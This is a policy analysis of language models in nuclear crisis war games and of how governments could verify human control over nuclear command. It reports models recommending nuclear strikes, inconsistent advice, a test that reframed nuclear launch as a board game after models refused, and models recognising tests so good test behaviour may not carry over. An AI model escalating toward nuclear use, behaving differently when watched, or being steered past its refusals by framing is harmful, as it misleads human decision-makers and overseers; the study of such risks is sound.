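Jensen and colleagues found that in 24 percent of the crisis prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some of its five runs and a non-nuclear option in others. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of prompts. An officer who asked once would not know whether a second try would produce the opposite advice. A model can also be consistent without being cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in these crises and also recommended nuclear use most often.

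Models also recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (about 10 percent). Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies. It also may not hold in other tests. In an earlier benchmark that Jensen led, models were most aggressive when they represented the United States or Britain, although that test covered more than nuclear options.

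Alarming language had a modest effect by comparison. Sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by at most about eight percentage points, and by about four for GPT-5.2. This makes it less likely that frightening scenario text alone explains what happened in Payne's games with deadlines.

Language had a larger effect in Touchent's test. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese prompt. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the rate from 40 to 93 percent, while an instruction to reason in Japanese gave 37 percent. A staff officer might add such an instruction without suspecting that it could change the model's advice.

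Instructions can also make a model more cautious. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera's game with one small model. Asking it, in fewer than 50 words, to think about ways to de-escalate cut the average escalation score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks. Making its output less random cut the score by 48 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. But they ran each version only ten times, and an equally short instruction could probably make a model more aggressive.

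### What the models' reasoning reveals

Models can write down their reasoning at every step, which human players rarely do. The models in Payne's simulations produced about 780,000 words. In Touchent's English runs where Claude Sonnet was already winning, the model launched in one of the 13 cases where it used moral language and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. A reviewer could treat the absence of moral language as a warning sign, though that absence may accompany the decision to launch without causing it.

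A model's written reasoning may also be a poor guide to why it chose an action. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic war games in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model seemed to be reproducing the historical record, which is worrying in a system that advises during a nuclear crisis, because such a crisis would have few close precedents.

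### Playing a leader and briefing one

A model playing a leader has to act every turn, whereas a model briefing a leader could report that the evidence is weak or suggest waiting for radar data. None of these tests rewarded such an answer, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their options did not include asking for more information. When they added "none of the above" in a small follow-up, models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers. Across all topics, models that chose it mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them.

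The tests also leave out the central problem of nuclear warning, which is determining whether an attack is real. In the first-strike scenario, Payne told both players that intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that the other side was about to launch, and gave them no way to check. A more relevant test would give a model conflicting sensor reports, some of them from false alarms, and record how often it advised waiting.

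Fictional stakes may also distort the results. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, so the test presented the decision as a move in a board game. This produced answers, but the models may have been less cautious than they would be if asked directly.

### Comparisons with human players

Payne's study had no human players, so it can't show that models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons in such a game. Comparing the study's results with the absence of nuclear war since 1945 isn't fair, because people also take more risks in games than in real crises. League and Dawson think games push players toward action, and Panda and Reddie say that war games, at least anecdotally, overstate people's willingness to use nuclear weapons.

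One researcher, Leo Keay, did find some agreement between models and people. Keay's article for the British defense think tank RUSI, *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, describes hundreds of runs of simulated future wars, including one between the United States and China over Taiwan. Nuclear use was usually limited and tended to come when a side was about to lose the regional war, not when its survival was in danger. Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises with human players. But the article gives no rates, and Keay gave the model material that included lessons from war games, so the two results are not fully independent.

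A fairer comparison would have people and models play the same game. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) did this by giving business students and six models identical briefings and options in four simulations. Researchers could do the same with nuclear scenarios and experienced officials.

### Human teams with a model adviser

Since governments say that people will decide, the most useful experiment would measure whether a model's advice changes what people decide. The closest published evidence comes from two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025, neither of them about nuclear use. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe a team that asked a model for a plan and discovered half an hour later that it lacked the necessary resources. One member still defended the plan: "The machine said it was okay." In the other exercise, students responding to a Chinese cyberattack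 settled on a policy far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation. Neither exercise had a comparison group without a model, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

In a policy brief on Rivera's study, Stanford's AI institute (HAI) cites a 2021 finding that war games with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use. This finding is only suggestive, because the games may have differed in ways other than automation and did not test language models as advisers.

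Nobody seems to have published a controlled experiment on nuclear decisions, although Jensen and colleagues call for studies of people working with models. Peter Rautenbach, writing for the European Leadership Network, similarly argues for studying how AI advice influences human nuclear choices. Researchers could randomly assign teams of officers and officials to work without an adviser, with a model, or with a human officer who gives the same advice as the model. Some crises should include a false warning. The advice should also vary at random between cautious and aggressive, so researchers can measure how far it moves a team in each direction.

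Such an experiment would need many people. Suppose 20 percent of teams would choose nuclear use without an adviser and 40 percent would with a language model advising them. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 80 teams in each group. With five people to a team, comparing just those two groups would take about 800 participants. Researchers could use fewer people if each team played several crises or if they measured smaller changes, such as whether a team raised its alert level or asked for more evidence.

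## Whether human control can be verified

A promise of human control is hard to check, even for the government that makes it. A government can at least examine its own system. The United States, for example, has certified nuclear equipment and inspected crews for decades. Rivals see very little of each other's command software and have no agreed way to inspect it.

A log, a signature or a turned key can prove that a person was present and acted. To establish that the person could have refused, a reviewer also needs to know what other information the person had, how long they had to consider it, and what happens to officers who refuse.

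### What the Pentagon certifies

American nuclear weapons must meet four standards of "surety", which covers safety, security and control. The standards, set out in a December 2024 Department of Defense instruction, require measures to prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident, a deliberate launch without a proper order, an inadvertent launch, and unauthorized access. Until then, they had not changed in substance since 1960, according to the department's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*. The new version extends the fourth standard to access by "digital means", but the changes take effect only once the armed services have rewritten their own rules. People, procedures, equipment and software must all be formally certified before they take part in nuclear operations.

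The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, revised 2022) contains detailed public rules for software. Its central idea is "human intent", an authorized person's action to start a step toward using the weapon. Engineers must trace each of these steps back to such an action. The last irreversible step generally needs two distinct human actions, but withdrawing consent takes only one, so that stopping is easier than starting. Designers should also avoid systems that go ahead unless someone intervenes, which favors having a person in the loop over one on the loop.

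The rules for checking this software are strict. For the most critical programs:

- An organization independent of the developer does the checking, and former checkers can't join the development team for at least three years.
- The checkers look for sabotage as well as mistakes.
- They keep their test methods from the developers, who therefore can't write software just to pass.
- Only the exact version that passed may enter service.

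The manual's chapters on verification do not mention machine learning, but some of their requirements would be hard for a large neural network to meet. The checkers evaluate source code, which should be "intelligible and easily audited". The manual also treats parameters and data files that affect a weapon system as software. A network's learned parameters would probably count as software too, and nobody can easily audit them.

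Software also may not modify its own instructions. A network that stops learning before certification might satisfy that rule. One that retrains and redeploys itself in service would violate at least the rule that only certified versions enter service. The Defense Innovation Unit favors this feature for its space-threat software. A program office can apply for a deviation from any requirement, so these rules are not an absolute ban.

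In 2025 the Air Force brought together more than 80 experts for three days to rewrite the manual. Segura reports in *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* that one aim was to give developers more flexibility. The head of the weapons safety division promised to help programs comply "without slowing you down". The article does not mention AI. The Air Force expected to publish the new edition that year but does not seem to have released it. Whether it keeps the requirement for intelligible code may affect human control more than another general promise would.

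Certification also has a narrow scope. The manual covers software that handles data for targeting, arming, launching or authorizing a weapon, along with some test and support software. Missile-warning software does not obviously belong to any of these categories. The manual explicitly exempts mission-planning software for aircraft, on the grounds that the operator establishes human intent by entering the target data. An operator can satisfy this rule by copying a program's recommended target without studying it. Certification is therefore good evidence that a program cannot arm a weapon by itself, but poor evidence that people remain in control when a program advises them.

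The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) sets a stricter standard for operations with nuclear explosives. It requires two independent safeguards against each credible way an unintended detonation could happen, so that one still works if the other fails. A similar rule for missile warning would require two independent ways to catch each credible false alarm. Someone would first have to list the credible false alarms, and doing that for a machine learning system is much harder than listing the ways a bomb could detonate by accident.

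### Inspections and exercises

The Pentagon continuously evaluates the reliability of people who work with nuclear weapons, and inspectors check whether their units follow the rules. Lin thinks AI could strengthen this kind of control by flagging financial trouble, misconduct or other warning signs for a person to review, and by helping confirm the identity of anyone who asks for access to a weapon.

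A good inspection result is weaker evidence that people could refuse, since a launch crew's main task is to carry out authentic orders. Exercises can provide evidence that people could refuse if they include warnings or recommendations that ought to be rejected. Examiners then have to compare how often people reject those with how often they reject sound ones.

Suppose two warning crews each receive 100 correct and 100 incorrect warnings from a computer. These numbers are invented:

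| | Correct warnings rejected | Incorrect warnings rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Crew A | 10 | 10 |
| Crew B | 10 | 80 |

Crew A sometimes says no, but its refusals are unrelated to whether the computer is right. They might look like healthy skepticism in a summary of the exercise, though only Crew B gives any sign of judging the warnings.

A short exercise provides only limited evidence of human control. A crew that catches all ten planted errors could still have a true miss rate of about 25 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Officers may also refuse more readily when they know no missiles are coming and nobody will punish them. Reviewers should therefore also examine what happened to people who expressed doubt in real incidents, such as Petrov and the American crews who reportedly lost their posts for taking eight minutes.

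Software tests have a similar problem. Recent language models often classify their situation as a possible test, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of how they would behave in a crisis.

### Fail-safe reviews

Certification and inspection usually deal with one system or unit at a time, while a fail-safe review examines how the whole arrangement could lead to nuclear use by accident, by mistake or without authorization. The Pentagon commissioned one in the early 1990s from a panel led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former American ambassador to the United Nations. Congress later required another. The United States conducted it in 2022, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

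In September 2026, Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for new "AI-informed" reviews in every nuclear-armed country that would be comprehensive, independent and periodic. In her view, AI may undermine assumptions that guided earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central, and that testers can adequately validate the technology. AI also interacts with many nuclear systems at once, so reviewers who examine equipment piece by piece could miss AI's effects. Su and colleagues add that a review should cover technical failures of AI models and threats to information security.

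Such a review would be the most promising tool for the upstream problem because it could cover more than the weapon and the launch order. Reviewers could sample finished intelligence assessments and try to trace each one to its sources. If they could not tell whether a language model had contributed to an assessment, neither could the president's advisers. The report about the Chinese ship in 2026, which an analyst prepared with a chatbot, would have been a good test case.

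The main difficulties are finding qualified, independent reviewers and keeping their reviews current. Reviewers need access to secret systems, and they need to understand both nuclear operations and advanced AI, a combination Williams considers rare. They also need to be independent of the organizations they review, which employ many of the people with the right clearances. About 30 years separated the two American reviews, but AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a review could be out of date before the government acted on it. Periodic reviews would probably need a supplement, such as a smaller review whenever a command changes a model used in warning or assessment.

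### A limit on the probability of accidental launch

A government using these tools would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Saltini and Pan propose borrowing an approach from the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators at first mostly prescribed safety features for reactors, without explicitly considering how likely particular accidents were. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study mapped the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimated their probabilities, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. The regulator used this method more widely after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. By 1986 it had set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation.

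A limit like this leaves engineers free to choose how to meet it. The regulator gives the example of a rule that a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by a rip cord or an automatic device. Saltini and Pan want the same freedom for nuclear command, because countries will use AI in different ways and the technology will keep changing.

They suggest that governments first agree on a general goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use. They would then set a number. Their example is a risk of accidental launch below 1 in 10 million per year. To find out whether a system meets the limit, analysts would draw an event tree for each kind of error that could start an accident. The tree branches at every safeguard, depending on whether it works. Here is one path through such a tree, with invented probabilities:

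| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| An AI system reports a threat that does not exist | 1 in 10 per year |
| Backup systems fail to correct the report | 1 in 100 |
| Officers fail to find the error in the source data | 1 in 100 |
| The leader orders a launch because of the report | 1 in 1,000 |

If the safeguards fail independently, the risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100 million per year, which is a tenth of the limit. Analysts would add the risks from all other starting errors. If the total were too high, the government would have to remove some uses of AI or improve the safeguards.

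Now suppose the officers and the backup systems depend partly on the same data, so that officers miss half of the errors that get past the backups. The risk rises to 1 in 2 million per year, five times the limit, even though the AI system is unchanged. The result depends heavily on how often safeguards fail together, which is difficult to measure. Testers who ran 300 trials without a miss could be 95 percent confident that the officers miss fewer than 1 error in 100. They could test the backup systems separately in the same way. But to show directly that both miss the same error less than once in 10,000 cases, they would need about 30,000 trials without a joint failure, which would take 82 years at one trial a day. No trial can establish how often a real president would order a launch on a false report.

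Critics can also object that nobody knows the failure rates of AI systems. Engineers can study similar reactor valves under similar conditions for decades, while a command might replace its warning model every year or two. Deliberate deception makes the problem worse. An enemy cannot make a valve fail more often by studying it from a distance, but an enemy who finds an input that fools a model can use it repeatedly. The model's error rate in ordinary operation would then be a poor guide to its error rate in a war.

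Saltini and Pan anticipate some of these objections. They acknowledge that the method handles human and organizational failures poorly, and they would keep several layers of safeguards whatever the calculations show. Even if governments find that they can't confidently quantify the risk, Saltini and Pan think the attempt would be worthwhile because it would reveal how inadequate a bare promise of human control is.

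An event tree seems more useful than the final risk estimate it produces. To draw the tree, a government has to identify safeguards that share a cause of failure. The tree can also help compare two versions of a system, even if both estimates are rough. Publishing a total could do harm, because officials under pressure could choose favorable guesses until the estimated risk fell below the limit, creating a false sense of security.

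The limit may also be too lenient compared with the 1986 benchmark for nuclear reactors. If all nine nuclear-armed states just met the limit, there would be about one accidental launch every 1.1 million years. At the 1986 benchmark, the world's roughly 400 power reactors would together have a large release about once every 2,500 years. Launches would be about 440 times rarer than large reactor releases, but a full-scale nuclear war would very likely do more than 440 times as much harm. Saltini and Pan allow that even 1 in 10 million might be an unacceptable risk.

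Lin offers criteria that do not require probabilities. He thinks a use of AI makes more sense the more of them it meets, but he would not add them up into a score, because they measure different things. The table gives rough ratings for three uses against these criteria.

| Lin's criterion | Predicting when parts will wear out | Filtering false missile tracks | Recommending action in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
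| Mistakes cost little | Usually | No | No |
| Companies do something similar | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | Very little | Very little |
| There is a clear right answer | Yes | Usually, but it may come too late | No |
| The system works without the AI | Yes | Yes, if the older software stays | Yes |
| Something independent can limit the damage | Yes | Yes, if radar data stays separate | Mainly the leader's own judgment |

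This gives a less precise answer than an event tree, but an outside reviewer could challenge each entry without needing a failure rate that nobody has.

### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

A government that had done all this would still have trouble convincing a rival. Lin points out that in past nuclear arms control, countries could generally see the weapons they were limiting, using satellites to observe missile tests and the construction of submarines and silos. Most AI development, however, takes place indoors and for civilian purposes. Inspectors could not tell what a computer was doing without seeing the code running on it, and a determined government could fairly easily disguise the code's purpose. Lin concludes that any international agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

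Even an honest inspection could soon be out of date, because a government could replace the software within minutes of the inspectors' departure, whereas a missile silo takes months to build. Inspectors might also learn what a country's warning software fails to detect and what it mistakes for an attack, so a more thorough inspection would be more dangerous for the country that allowed it. With a large neural network, even full access might not be enough to verify human control, because the inspectors could not read the network's rules any better than its owners can.

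Lin's argument is strongest for AI that could help one country destroy another's nuclear forces, for example by locating submarines. Each side would gain from cheating, and an unverifiable agreement gives little protection against that. But a promise never to let a machine launch nuclear weapons can be fairly credible to a rival without inspection, because leaders don't want to lose control of their own arsenals.

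Those reasons weaken as the promise covers more of the process. Su and colleagues suggest that some states resist commitments to human control because they hope AI will give them a strategic advantage. A government that fears falling behind might automate most of its threat assessment while truthfully promising that a person will make the launch decision. Broader promises, which include "informing" the decision, would protect human control better if kept, but rivals have less reason to believe them.

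Some measures that help human control are easier to verify because they don't involve software. Under New START, the last US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, and they could have used similar methods to confirm that a missile had none. If two countries removed the warheads from their silo missiles, each could gain some assurance that the other was not about to launch those missiles, whatever programs it used to analyze radar data. Such inspections would still require political trust, but neither country would have to reveal how its warning system works.

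### What rivals can exchange without inspection

Su and colleagues accept that verification is limited and look for smaller steps, such as agreeing on definitions. They report that in China, "nuclear command, control and communications" (NC3) refers primarily to software and applications for technical command systems. The American term is broader. If both countries promised to keep a certain kind of AI out of NC3, they could be promising different things without knowing it. Su and colleagues also want nuclear-armed states to identify which features of AI they find destabilizing and how the resulting risks would appear in each function of a command system.

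They also propose that governments publish their policies on AI in nuclear forces. Officials have disclosed little so far. In December 2024 the commander of Russia's land-based missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, told a newspaper that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". He said the AI his forces were introducing, even for some routine operations, had not yet been fully studied. His statement is useful, but "currently" leaves room for a different policy later, and outsiders can't check what the routine operations are.

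The table sets out what Su and colleagues' main proposals could tell a rival.

| Proposal | Precedent | What a rival could learn | What it could not check |
|---|---|---|---|
| National declarations | Existing promises of human control | The official policy | Whether practice follows it |
| Shared safety practices | Cooperation on coded locks | How the other side says it tests AI | Whether it does those tests |
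| Hotlines for AI incidents | The 1963 Moscow-Washington hotline and a 2013 US-Russian link for cyber incidents | The other side's explanation of an event | Whether the explanation is true |
| Rules of conduct for AI-enabled forces | Soviet-American agreements of 1972 and 1989 on incidents at sea and dangerous military activities | Whether ships, aircraft and drones keep to the rules | Which software controls them |
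| A ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems | None in force | Whether a country openly fields such a system | Whether a drone can act without its operator |

Rules of conduct are the most likely to be verifiable, because a navy can see whether a drone comes too close to its submarine without knowing how the drone's software works. But these rules don't cover what happens inside a command center, where most concerns about human control arise. Su and colleagues want the ban to include every platform that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so that a government can't avoid it by calling a nuclear drone conventional. They believe that no autonomous nuclear system is in operation yet. If so, the ban would be easier to accept now than after someone has built one.

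Incident notices would address a danger from the Cold War. In June 1980, a false warning put American bombers on alert, and American officials could only hope that Soviet officers would not misread the alert. A prompt message could have explained it, but Soviet officers might still have suspected a trick, since a country preparing a surprise attack would want to send the same message. A notice would therefore work best if the two governments had used the channel for years to report minor faults and had found each other's reports accurate. Su and colleagues think hotlines could be particularly relevant for India and Pakistan, and mention the spread of AI-generated fakes during those countries' conflict in May 2025.

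Governments would find it much harder to exchange evidence that their people could refuse. They could invite foreign observers to watch officers review a simulated warning, but this would show only that officers were present during the demonstration. Publishing how often crews rejected false warnings would be better evidence, but it might also force a government to reveal how often they rejected real ones, which would help an attacker. A government could more safely disclose its procedures, such as who may stop a warning, on what grounds, and whether they see data from a source the AI doesn't process. A rival couldn't verify these disclosures, but it could compare them over time and ask about contradictions.

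No existing forum is well suited to such exchanges. The meetings of the five recognized nuclear powers leave out India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, and the UN talks on autonomous weapons concern conventional arms. Su and colleagues consider a new forum for AI and nuclear weapons unrealistic, and would start with bilateral talks and existing informal groups. Officials from some states without nuclear weapons worry that emphasizing human control could make it seem legitimate for humans to decide to use nuclear weapons. Because of such concerns, the United States left a sentence on human control over nuclear weapons out of a 2023 declaration on military AI for which it was seeking wide support.

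*AI and Nuclear Command* (Arms Control Today, November 2026) argues for cooperative agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The same issue reported that nuclear-weapon states were consulting while President Trump talked about denuclearization. Common definitions and a channel for incident notices would be realistic first requests in such consultations, because neither requires a government to open its software to a rival.
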